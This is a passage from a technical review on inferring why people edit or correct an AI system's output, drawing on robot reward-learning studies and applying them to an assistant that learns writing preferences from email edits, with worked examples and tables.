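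A longer list of possible reasons is less likely to omit the true one, but an omission is harder to notice. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem, because in a rich enough hypothesis space some hypothesis will explain almost any single input. The learner then attributes any small mismatch to noise rather than to a missing reason.

The more irrelevant features a learner considers, the more likely it is that at least one will match the edits by chance. Suppose each irrelevant feature is equally likely to go up or down in an edit, independently of the others and of earlier edits. The chance that a given feature moves in the same direction in five edits in a row is 1 in 16. With three irrelevant features, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. With a hundred, it is 99.8%, so the learner will almost certainly find a consistent feature to credit, whether or not the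 true reason is on the list.

Using ten edits instead of five brings that figure back down to 18%, so removing coincidences takes fairly little extra data. Correlations like the one in the thousand client emails are harder to remove, and only edits from different situations will help.

One could also do without a list. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) has robots learn rewards without predefined features, so that users don't have to engineer features for every new task. The equivalent for text would be a neural network that scores whole emails. Such a model's design excludes no feature, but with few examples it can fit almost anything. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) included a similar learner as a baseline in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. It learned from the raw positions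 of a robot and its surroundings, and they tested it after moving the goal or the relevant object. On a scale where 0 is the worst path and 1 the best, it scored between 0.31 and 0.62 depending on the task, while paths picked at random scored between 0.34 and 0.62.

### Teaching the learner a new feature

A robot that detects a gap in its list can ask the person to fill it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) built a robot that does this whenever β̂ falls below a threshold. It asks for a "feature trace" rather than more demonstrations of the whole task, which would mix the new feature with everything else the person cares about. To teach distance from the laptop, the person holds the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

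The feature should only decrease along a trace, and a neural network learns a function φ that respects this order. To allow for unsteady hands, the researchers use the noisily rational formula again, with φ in place of the reward. Each pair of states in a trace provides one comparison, so a single arm movement of average length (39 states) provides 741. The robot adds the learned feature to its list, then returns to the push it could not explain and learns from it using the longer list.

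On a real arm, rewards learned in this way were closer to the true ones than those a neural network learned from demonstrations, whatever the amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), although the demonstrations contained more states. Twelve non-experts also taught three features in a simulator, and their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. Combined with an expert's corrections, these features still led to better rewards than expert demonstrations did.

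The researchers told these people which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people who have just made a correction can identify their own reason and turn it into traces. Nearly everybody can show "further from the laptop", but "comfort" would be harder. Correlation was a problem here too. Positions and orientations varied together, which made training on both surprisingly difficult, so the researchers used one or the other.

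For text, a user might write the same greeting five times, from stiff to chatty. Because that is tedious, a language model could write the versions and the user could put them in order. A series like this couldn't teach the assistant about the false shipping date, because a learned feature depends only on the system's input, which doesn't include the real date. The assistant would need access to the order-tracking page to list that reason in a usable form. Without that access, it could still list "the user knew something that isn't in the context", which would have covered many of the clinical notes that Jeong and colleagues studied.

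### Having a language model propose reasons

Asking the user takes up the user's time, and a language model has read a great deal about why people do things. The main method of Peng and colleagues, ALGAE, uses this knowledge to extend a robot's list one feature at a time:

1. The robot fits weights to its current features and computes the best path under them.
2. A language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, reads a description of the task, the person's demonstration and the robot's inferior path. It names one feature, not yet on the list, that explains what the person did better.
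3. The language model writes code to compute that feature, and the robot adds it to the list.
4. The robot fits the weights again. If its new path is close enough to the demonstration it stops, and otherwise it returns to the second step.

The comparison in the second step mattered. When the researchers instead asked the language model for all relevant features at once, without showing it the two paths, it tended to list many irrelevant ones. In three simple grid worlds with new goals, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the same scale from worst path to best, while the features listed all at once scored about 0.86. With a simulated robot arm, ALGAE scored 0.66 to 0.90, and the features listed at once scored 0.51 to 0.58. However, when the missing feature was distance from a person, ALGAE did no better than a language model that had guessed both features and weights.

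An edit already provides two versions to compare, the system's best attempt and the user's revision. CIPHER relies on much the same ability when it has a language model describe the preference behind an edit. But parts of ALGAE would be harder to apply to edits. It decided when to stop by comparing paths using the true features, which a real learner doesn't have. Its prompt also asks for only one feature, the most likely if several are possible. For the client email, "shorter" would be a reasonable answer, and once the new weights reproduced the edit, nothing would trigger a search for other explanations. To avoid misattribution, a learner should probably ask for several candidate reasons, including some unrelated to style, and keep them all until the evidence distinguishes between them.

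The possible reasons can also come from the behaviour of several people. Wojtowicz and colleagues build a shared list of dimensions from many people's judgments, then learn each person's preferences along those dimensions. This should help more with common reasons than with unusual ones.

Language models can also shorten the list of possible reasons, which helps because a long list easily produces false explanations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) gave a robot eight features, four of which were distances to irrelevant objects such as an apple and a fork. They showed GPT-5.2 the task and the list, asked which features a typical person would consider necessary, and dropped the others. Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), uses a gentler filter. The language model estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, and the more likely that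 is, the more strongly the robot's prior pulls the feature's weight towards zero. In simulation, this step alone improved on the standard method, but it accounted for only part of the full method's gain.

Both studies start from a list that somebody has supplied, and a filter cannot add a cause that was left off it. A filter can also remove the true cause, because it is based on what people typically want. Suppose a user removes every semicolon because one client's email program garbles them. A model asked what people usually want from an email might well drop semicolons from the list, and the learner would then attribute the edits to whatever else changed. The gentler filter is safer here because enough edits can still move a feature's weight away from zero, whereas they cannot bring back a deleted feature.

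A user's request also gives hints about which reasons are relevant. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to work out which parts of the robot's state an instruction concerns. The paper reports that feeding the instruction to the reward model was not enough by itself, because the reward model could still overfit to accidental correlations.

### Which reasons language models favour

If a language model proposes the reasons, its biases determine which ones it lists. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured such biases in two versions of GPT-3. They gave each model 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment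 or subject. They then tested the model on texts where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

Both models relied much more on sentiment than on alternatives such as length and punctuation. In tasks with pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the version without instruction training tended to use shallow features, like the words the two texts shared, while the version trained to follow instructions relied more on meaning. Neither had a clear bias toward either the toxicity of a comment or, say, the religion it mentioned.

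The researchers also tried to steer the models towards the less favoured feature. The instruction-trained version initially followed that feature in 30.5% of test cases. Replacing half of the examples with ones that ruled out the other feature added 21 percentage points, an instruction naming the less favoured feature added 24, and a short explanation after each example added 34. So a stated reason moved the model more than unambiguous examples did. Length was particularly hard to teach. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, an instruction to use length raised the model's use of it only from 27% of cases to 34%. The same kind of instruction raised its use of genre (government reports versus fiction) from 29% to 71%.

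These models are long out of date, so their preferences are little evidence of what current models prefer. The method is still useful because anyone can run the same test on the model they plan to use to explain the edits. If a current model shared GPT-3's preference for meaning over length, it would tend to conclude that the user edited the client email to change its tone, even if the user only wanted it shorter.

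Later work has looked at other tendencies. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) examines a bias that researchers had studied in models trained on a task but largely ignored in models that learn from examples in a prompt. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tests whether models find the simplest hypothesis that accounts for a set of observations. Human annotators in that study had to choose the most concise hypothesis that coherently explained the observations. This standard is sensible for logic puzzles but may mislead with edits, which often have more than one cause. For example, "the user wants formality" is more concise than "the date was wrong, and then the jokes no longer suited the news", even when the second explanation is the correct one.

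The wording of the evidence can affect which explanation a model prefers. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested whether models that handle both pictures and text generalise from an object's shape or its colour when the examples fit both. The same model could lean differently depending on whether it saw pictures or read descriptions, and in descriptions it favoured whichever property came first. If that holds for edits, a model told that an edit made the text "shorter and more formal" would favour brevity as the reason, and reversing the order would make it favour formality. A system can guard against this by describing each edit in both orders and distrusting any reason it infers from only one of them.

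## Modelling how people edit

The likelihoods in the previous section's table, such as 0.6 for formality, were made up. A real learner has to estimate how probable an edit would be under each reason on its list, and that depends on how people edit. Someone who wants a formal email and has an hour to spare could rewrite the jokes in a formal tone. If they delete them instead, they may well want the email shorter too. Someone with two minutes only has time to delete, so the same deletion is very weak evidence that they want a shorter email.

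### An edit as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Interpreting the choice requires knowing which options the person had and what behaviour each one stands for. In a comparison, the options are the two items shown, and each stands for itself. When someone switches a robot off, the options are to switch it off, which stands for the robot staying where it is, or to do nothing, which stands for the robot carrying on. The noisily rational model then implies that the person probably prefers stopping to whatever the robot was about to do.

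Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a person's change to a robot's motion, and both also apply to text. If the learner treats the change as an "improvement", it assumes the person chose between the original and their own version, as in the two-option formula used so far. If it treats the change as a "correction", it assumes the person chose this push from all the pushes they could have made. For a text edit, the alternatives are everything the user could have written instead. The second interpretation can reveal more about what the user wants, but the learner never observes the alternatives and may get them wrong.

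A made-up extension of the client email example shows how much the alternatives matter. As before, β is 5, the draft scores 0.2 on both brevity and formality, and the version the user sent scores 0.8 on both. Suppose the user could also have cut other passages and kept the jokes (0.8 on brevity, 0.2 on formality), or rewritten the email formally at its full length (0.2 and 0.8). The table gives the probability that each kind of user would send the version that scores 0.8 on both.

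| Options | Wants only brevity (1, 0) | Wants only formality (0, 1) | Wants both (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and sent version | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus cutting other passages | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a full-length formal rewrite | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

With two options, the three users again can't be told apart. Adding the second way to shorten the email favours formality over brevity by almost two to one, because a user who only wanted a short email could just as well have cut something else. Adding the formal rewrite cancels that advantage, and wanting both becomes the best explanation.

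The last row is right only if the user would really have considered rewriting 300 words. Jeon and colleagues note that their model can take a person's effort into account. One simple way is to subtract a cost from the reward:

P(y′) ∝ exp(β·[r(x, y′) − c(y, y′)])

Here c(y, y′) is the effort of turning the draft y into the version y′, and the probabilities of all the options add up to one. If c is 0.6 for the formal rewrite and 0 for the other options, the probabilities are 0.49 for the user who wants only brevity and 0.87 for the one who wants only formality. Both are close to the middle row.

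Edit distance is a crude measure of this effort. Deleting a paragraph takes a second but may count as 400 deletions, whereas correcting one digit of a shipping date may take a phone call to the warehouse.

### When the learner assumes the wrong options

A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper, bigger pack beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to introduce a study of what happens when a learner is wrong about the options a person chose from.

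They simulated a person choosing a path across a grid in which some squares contained lava. The learner saw the chosen path but assumed the wrong set of available paths. For each kind of mismatch, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets in each of four grids. They measured regret as the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the right set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

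| Options the learner assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Learner's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

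The median regret was zero in every row, so most mismatches did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large errors, the largest with a regret of 24.7. The worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst of all the options the learner assumes they had, because the learner then infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person had only two paths, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed the person had turned down shorter paths with less lava, and inferred that the person liked long paths and lava.

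The same could happen with an email. Suppose a user who likes short emails cuts a 300-word draft to 200 words because they don't have time to cut more. A learner that assumes the user was choosing between versions of 90, 120 and 200 words will conclude that they like long emails. The learner can easily avoid this by including the original draft among the options, since the user could always have sent it unchanged. Then, if the edit is an improvement, the edited version can't be the worst option.

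Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes the case in the last row less likely. But they drew most of their sets at random, and people don't overlook options at random. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so missed a single path that avoided the lava. The learner assumed that the person had considered and rejected that path, and had a regret of 0.67.

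Editing probably resembles that test. Nobody thinks of every way to rewrite 300 words, so a large set of possible rewrites will usually contain better versions than any the user considered. Including many rewrites but penalizing the laborious ones seems safer than treating them all as equally available.

### Text the user leaves alone

Effort also makes people stop editing before the text is as they want it. Suppose a user mildly dislikes the sign-off "Warmest wishes". Changing it would raise the reward by 0.1, but the effort would subtract 0.2, so with β at 5 they leave it alone 62% of the time. A learner that ignores effort predicts that this user would leave it only 38% of the time, and that someone who likes it to the same degree would leave it 62% of the time. After three emails with the sign-off intact, this learner multiplies the odds that the user likes it by 4.5. If it took effort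 into account, the factor would be 2.3. Greater effort would bring the factor closer to 1, which would mean that leaving the sign-off alone is no evidence at all.

Medical notes show that people leave in text they would not approve of. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers presumably didn't want the errors that remained. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. So if a user never adds a sentence that the assistant left out, that is especially weak evidence that they didn't want it. Checking also takes time. In a simulation the review covers, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

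Tests with simulated users can make the problem worse. In the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built for CIPHER, the simulated user edits a draft only after judging it unsatisfactory. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* that a learner then can't distinguish a draft that meets 65% of the user's preferences from one that meets all of them.

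### How the draft shapes the edited version

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also show how a draft can influence the text that replaces it. They asked a language model to play a user who wants summaries in a style suited to young children. The assistant had wrongly inferred that this user liked questions and answers, so it summarised an encyclopedia article on hot dogs as four question-and-answer pairs. The simulated user made the language childlike, with "yummy" toppings and "super popular" sausages, but kept all four questions. When it summarised the article without seeing a draft, it wrote two short paragraphs with no questions.

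This is one example with a language model as the editor, so it doesn't show how strongly drafts influence people. But the mechanism is plausible for anyone who would rather adjust a text than start again. It can also make errors persist. If the assistant adds the questions by mistake and the user leaves them in, a learner that treats the edited version as an example of what the user wants will add them again.

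To solve this, the researchers built a new benchmark in which the assistant and the simulated user write separately. Real users would gain little from an assistant if they had to write everything themselves.

A learner can avoid much of the problem by learning only from what changed. Shivaswamy and Joachims's update adds the change in each feature to that feature's weight. The edit is therefore evidence that the user prefers childlike language, but the weight on the question format stays the same because the format appears in both versions.

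Some users avoid the draft's influence by discarding it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting, who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started 42% of the messages from a blank reply. When they used the draft, only 43% of their replies kept more than a tenth of its text, or about a quarter of all messages. A model trained only on edited drafts misses the replies written from scratch, which may well be where the drafts were worst.

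Jeon and colleagues propose learning from a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give, as well as from the feedback itself. In their simulation, a person could either correct a robot or switch it off. A learner that considered why the person had not used the other option could rule out more reward functions. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, this reasoning increased the learner's regret. Similarly, if a clinician starts from a blank page out of habit instead of editing a draft, that choice isn't evidence that the draft was bad.

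### Corrections of fact

A single edit can combine several changes, as in one pair of messages from the Dutch-speaking study. The draft told a patient that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and that it was best to send a sample after that. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy, named the test the patient was due to have, advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. A learner with only style features would attribute the whole edit to length and warmth.

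The opposite error may be more common. Because drafts tend to be too long, brevity may get the credit for many edits that were really about facts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI-drafted replies were generally longer than those clinicians wrote themselves, and that nearly all the AI drafts needed edits.

Clinicians also mix factual and stylistic changes in medical notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, they often corrected names, medication doses and test details. They also turned long paragraphs into bullet lists, moved information under other headings and removed duplicated text. Correcting a dose may change a single character and leave every style feature unchanged, yet it can matter more than all the other changes together. A learner that weights changes by their size will give the dose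 correction too little weight.

A reasonable precaution is to treat changes to names, numbers and dates as factual corrections unless the same kind of change recurs. A user who changes "5 pm" to "17:00" in every email probably prefers the 24-hour format.

### What professional writers change

Jeong and colleagues criticise Gao and colleagues for relying entirely on simulated edits that were not based on how real users edit. A large collection of real edits, with a reason attached to each, comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*. They paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to improve 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, by three language models of the time. The writers made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph, and chose one of seven reasons for each:

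- Awkward word choice and phrasing (28%)
- Poor sentence structure (20%)
- Unnecessary or redundant exposition (18%)
- Cliché (17%)
- Purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense (the remaining 17% or so)

The categories came from a pilot study in which eight writers edited 25 paragraphs each and described their reasons in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories. All eight writers had used labels from at least four of these categories, and three had used labels from all seven.

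This is hard to reconcile with CIPHER's assumption that one hidden preference causes every edit in a round, unless that preference is a long list. Some of the reasons also have opposite effects on length, since removing redundant exposition shortens a text and adding specific detail usually lengthens it. A learner that tracks only length might infer that a writer who does both has no consistent preference.

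An edit can also have more than one legitimate reason. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and all three objected to a line about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and replaced it in different ways, while the third called it redundant and deleted it. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept both labels, since a cliché often tells readers what they could have worked out for themselves.

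The passages these writers marked had an average overlap score of 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap. The score fell to 0.23 when the reason also had to match. So even where professionals objected to the same words, they gave the same reason less than half the time. A learner that infers a person's reason from the edited text alone shouldn't be very confident in it.

The three writers also differed in how much they changed, averaging 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. The two who made fewer edits may not have minded some of what the third changed, or they may have noticed it and let it pass, but the edited text doesn't show which.

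How much a person edits a text is also a weak guide to how much they dislike it. The writers scored each paragraph before editing it, and the score's correlation with edit distance was only −0.31. Even paragraphs with the top score received 2.4 edits on average. The writers spent about seven minutes on each paragraph. Few people will spend that long on 200 words of an email, so everyday edits probably leave more problems unfixed.

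Partial editing can mislead a learner in two ways. Suppose a user dislikes exclamation marks and removes two of the five in a draft. A learner that treats the edited version as ideal infers that the user wants three, while one that learns from the change at least infers that the user wants fewer. If the user proofreads client emails more carefully than others, the learner may also get the scope of the preference wrong and infer that it applies only to emails to clients.

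None of the seven categories covers factual errors, so the writers' data can't show how often factual corrections are mistaken for stylistic ones. The writers were also improving paragraphs in general, rather than preparing their own messages to send. The data are better evidence that one editor has many reasons for making changes than of how common each reason would be in email.

### When people step in

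The timing of a correction may also be evidence of the reason for it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using data from an earlier experiment, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). In that experiment, 120 people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to place shapes in holes of the matching colour. The robot sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could take hold of it at any time to correct it. They made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 attempts. The robot followed fixed routes and everyone received the full bonus, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

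Wang and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict whether and when somebody would step in to correct a robot. One version used only the efficiency of the robot's path, based on the usual assumption that people step in when the behaviour is no longer good enough. Another used seven features, including whether the robot was heading straight for the goal and moving with consistent speed and direction. The second version predicted corrections more accurately across 200 random splits of the data. Removing any single feature made no drastic difference, so the decision to step in seems to depend on several aspects of the motion.

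They then used the timing to infer where the person wanted the shape to go. At the start of a correction, the learner has data on where the person has taken hold of the arm and which way they are pushing it. Adding the timing to these data improved its estimate of the goal, except when the data included corrections made at the very end of the robot's path. Once the correction was over, timing no longer helped, because people usually let go of the arm very close to the goal.

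The timing of corrections also depends on what people think of the robot. Wang and colleagues report that in the earlier experiment people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot appeared more competent. So an early correction doesn't necessarily mean there was a serious fault.

A saved draft and its edited version don't show when or in what order the user made each change, so a text assistant would need a record of both. Such records are feasible, since the software that Chakrabarty and colleagues used logged every edit in order. In the client email, a user who goes straight to the shipping date and deletes the joke afterwards is probably reacting to the date. A user who cuts three passages from top to bottom in ten seconds may just be in a hurry.

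Interpreting the delays would be harder than with a robot. A person sees a robot's mistake as it happens, but a draft is usually complete when the user opens it, so the time before the first change also depends on reading speed, where the problem is and interruptions. The closest equivalent to the robot case is an assistant that writes while the user watches and can interrupt. As with estimating β, the learner would also need edits whose reasons are known.

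Timing may still help more with text than it did with the robot. It could add little there because the point where a person let go of the arm was almost enough to identify the goal, whereas the reason for an edit is seldom clear from the finished edit.

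## Dividing credit among the features that changed

An edit usually changes several features at once, and the learner has to turn those changes into new weights. Losey and colleagues derived two rules for updating the weights when a person pushes a robot arm. One credits every feature that changed, and the other credits only the one that changed most. Both rules are simple enough to work out by hand, but either can credit the wrong feature.

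### Crediting every change

For the robot, the draft y is the path the arm plans to follow. The robot bends this path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the edited version, y′. The derivation has three steps:

1. Assume that the person is noisily rational and dislikes effort. The exact probability of a correction depends on every path the person could have preferred, and working that out takes too long while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues use an approximation that compares only two paths: P(y′) ≈ exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − λ‖y′ − y‖²). The last term is the person's effort.
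2. Give the weights a bell-shaped prior, centred on the old weights, with variance α.
3. Find the most probable weights. Taking logarithms, this means maximising w·[φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)] − ‖w − w_old‖²/(2α). The effort term drops out because it does not contain w.

Setting the slope to zero gives the rule:

w_new = w_old + α[φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)]

The new weights are the old ones plus a step size times the change in each feature. In the derivation, the step size is the variance of the prior, so a learner that is less sure of its old weights should take bigger steps.

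With a step size of 1, this is Shivaswamy and Joachims's coactive learning update. *Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation* (2015) applies this framework to translations that users correct, and reports that translation error converged even though the corrected versions were not ideal.

The approximation in the first step compares only two versions, so the rule leaves out the other versions the user could have written and the effort of writing them.

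In another email to a client, the user's edit raises brevity by 0.6, formality by 0.2 and plainness of layout by 0.1, all on scales from 0 to 1. The weights start at zero and the step size is 0.5.

| Feature | Change | New weight if every change gets credit | New weight if only the largest does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Formality | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Plain layout | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

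The first rule can't distinguish incidental changes from intended ones. If the user wanted only brevity, it gives a third of the credit to features they didn't care about, and if they wanted only formality, it gives those features more than three quarters.

### Crediting only the largest change

The second rule is meant to reduce unintended learning, for example when somebody pushes a cup of coffee closer to the table and also tilts it. Losey and colleagues assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, and the robot has to work out which one. The intended feature can change from one moment to the next.

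Suppose the person wants to raise the weight on feature i. If the robot raised that weight itself and planned a new path, all the features of the path might change. Call the direction of that change Jᵢ. A perfect correction would change the features in exactly this direction, and a clumsy one would change them in roughly this direction. The model is

P(Δφ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · Δφ|)

where Δφ lists the changes the person actually made. The robot picks the feature with the highest probability and updates only that weight.

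Computing Jᵢ is too slow for a moving arm, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. Jᵢ · Δφ then reduces to the change in feature i, and the robot credits only the feature that changed most. In the email example, brevity gets 0.30 and the other two features get nothing, which is wrong if the user wanted formality.

The simplification can change which feature gets the credit. Formal emails tend to be shorter, so an assistant that cared more about formality might also write much shorter and slightly plainer emails. Suppose J is (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) for formality and (1, 0, 0) for brevity, in the order of the table. The dot products with the observed changes are 0.64 for formality and 0.60 for brevity, so the full model credits formality even though brevity changed three times as much. A text assistant has more time than a moving arm, so it could estimate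 J by writing drafts under different weights and measuring their features.

The largest-change rule also depends on how each feature is scaled. If formality ran from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the same edit would change it by 1.0, and the rule would credit formality. If the learner counted length in words, the rule would almost always credit length. Losey and colleagues scaled their features to have the same sensitivity, but formality and length have no natural common unit. One option is to divide each feature's change by the typical size of that feature's changes in the user's edits. If brevity usually changes by 0.5 and formality by 0.05, then this edit's 0.2 change in formality is more unusual than its change in brevity.

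Scale also affects the rule that credits every change. Multiplying the formality scale by five makes the new weight five times as large. The learner then multiplies that weight by a feature that is also five times as large, so formality counts for 25 times as much in the next draft.

### Choosing between the rules

The largest-change rule is the better choice when people want one thing at a time and the side effects of their edits are small. Those conditions are plausible for a robot arm, where many side effects are slips of the hand, but less so for text, where deleting a paragraph is quick and changes the length a lot, whatever the reason for deleting it. Crediting every change is safer when the user may want several things, or when the feature they care about tends to change only a little.

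A test from Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, makes the comparison more exact. They ask whether an update brings the weights closer to the true ones, which happens when

α²‖g‖² < 2α(e · g)

Here g is the list of changes that the rule credits, and e is the gap between the true weights and the current ones. Suppose the true weight is 1 for formality and 0 for the other two features. The squared distance between the current and true weights starts at 1. Crediting every change reduces it to 0.90, while crediting only brevity increases it to 1.09. But if every change is credited again after a second identical edit, the squared distance rises to 1.01, slightly above its starting value.

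Later edits can also correct a mistake. Suppose the next task is a letter of complaint, and the assistant can write a short version (0.8 for brevity, 0.4 for formality) or a longer, more formal one (0.5 and 0.8). Both versions have the same layout. Both rules have given brevity too much weight, so the assistant writes the short version. The user, who cares only about formality, edits it into the longer one.

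Crediting every change moves the weight on brevity to 0.15 and the weight on formality to 0.30, and the assistant would then write the formal version. The largest-change rule raises formality only to 0.20 and leaves brevity at 0.30. The short version still scores higher, by 0.32 to 0.31, so the user has to make the same edit again.

Shivaswamy and Joachims's guarantee depends on this kind of repair. The assistant always writes the draft that scores highest on its current weights, so the user's edited version can't score higher, and the update can't reinforce those weights. If the user keeps making real improvements, mistaken weights can't keep growing unchecked. The proof doesn't carry over to the largest-change rule, which may never credit the feature the user cares about. Even with the first rule, the user has to correct the weights by editing one unsatisfactory draft after another.

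### Tests on robots

Losey and colleagues first tested whether learning from pushes was useful. Ten people corrected a robot that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. One version of the robot learned from each push, and the other gave way and then returned to its original plan. Participants used less force and spent less time correcting the version that learned, and it did the tasks better (p < 0.0001 for each). But only one weight was unknown in each task, so there was no credit to divide and the two rules were identical.

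They then compared the rules in simulation. A robot carried coffee across a flat world, and the simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table but didn't care how close it came to their body. When the person made perfect corrections, the robot learned the right weights under both rules. The researchers then made the corrections noisy and added a bias, so that the person tended to pull the cup towards themselves while lowering it. The person now had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 timesteps when it credited every change, compared with 3.56 when it credited only the largest. The extra corrections were needed because the robot had wrongly learned early on that distance from the person mattered, and the person had to undo this.

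This result supports the largest-change rule in the situation it was designed for, where the side effect is usually smaller than the intended change. If a simulated person had pulled the cup further sideways than down, the rule could have credited the wrong feature.

The second user study tested both rules on a real robot arm. Twelve people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm as it carried a cup. In one task it carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed participants the path to teach and compared the weights the robot learned with the true ones.

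| Measure | One fault: height | Two faults: height and angle |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Largest-change rule better (p < 0.0001) |
| Error in the cup's angle on the learned path | Largest-change rule better | Largest-change rule better |
| Error in height on the learned path | Largest-change rule worse (p < 0.001) | Largest-change rule better (p < 0.0001) |
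| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with the largest-change rule | Fewer with the largest-change rule |

The error in height is surprising when height was the only fault, because a rule that assumes a single intention might be expected to do best when the person has only one. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as the teaching task gets more complex. Another possible reason is that the robot learned nothing about height whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

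Participants thought the robot with the largest-change rule was better at learning what they meant (p = 0.031) and needed less undoing (p < 0.01). But they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching it, and neither the time they spent nor the force they used differed significantly between the rules.

The study is hard to apply to text for two reasons. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using, so people could adapt their pushes to it, whereas few users know how an assistant learns from their edits. The study also had only two unknown weights, and with 20 style features, the largest change is much more likely to be incidental.

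Mehta and colleagues later used the largest-change rule as a baseline. They point out that learning one weight at a time slows the robot down. Their own method keeps the rule that credits every change and adds a correction, which a neural network learns beforehand from simulated people. The network is trained using a prior over what people are likely to want, and it learns to move the weights closer to their true values even when a push is noisy.

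Twelve people taught a robot arm three tasks using this method, the largest-change rule, and a method based on situational confidence, which ignores pushes that no known feature explains. With the new method, people spent less time correcting and the robot ended up closer to the right behaviour (p < 0.05 for both). With the two older methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections.

The prior included two of the three tasks, which gave the method an advantage. In simulations of a robot arm, the method did no better than the alternatives when the prior was wrong. Still, the results suggest that knowing what people usually want can matter as much as the choice of rule. A text assistant could get such a prior from other users.

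### Combining several edits

The rule that credits every change keeps a running total. After several edits, each weight equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of that feature's changes. Changes in a consistent direction accumulate, and the others tend to cancel out. Suppose a user who cares only about formality makes four edits:

| Edit | Change in brevity | Change in formality |
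|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Total | 0 | +1.0 |

With a step size of 0.5, the running total gives brevity a weight of 0 and formality a weight of 0.50, which is correct. The largest-change rule learns nothing from these edits. It credits only brevity, which changed most in every edit, and those credits cancel out.

In a running total, one large change can outweigh several small ones. Suppose three edits change brevity by 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1, and each raises formality by 0.2. The totals are 1.0 and 0.6, so brevity gets more credit although it can't explain the third edit. The two-option formula for noisily rational choice favours formality instead. With β at 10 and a weight of 1 on the only feature the user cares about, the probability of preferring all three edited versions is 0.27 if that feature is brevity and 0.68 if it is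 formality. This is because a large improvement in brevity can't raise the probability of an edit above 1, while a single edit in the wrong direction greatly lowers the probability of all three. A learner can use this evidence if it stores the edits and refits all its weights, but not if it stores only the totals.

Another approach is to track how sure the learner is of each weight. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace the single step size with a matrix from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. More uncertain weights get larger steps. In the simplest case, each feature's change reflects only its own weight, and the step size is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of that weight and N is the variance of the noise in the edits.

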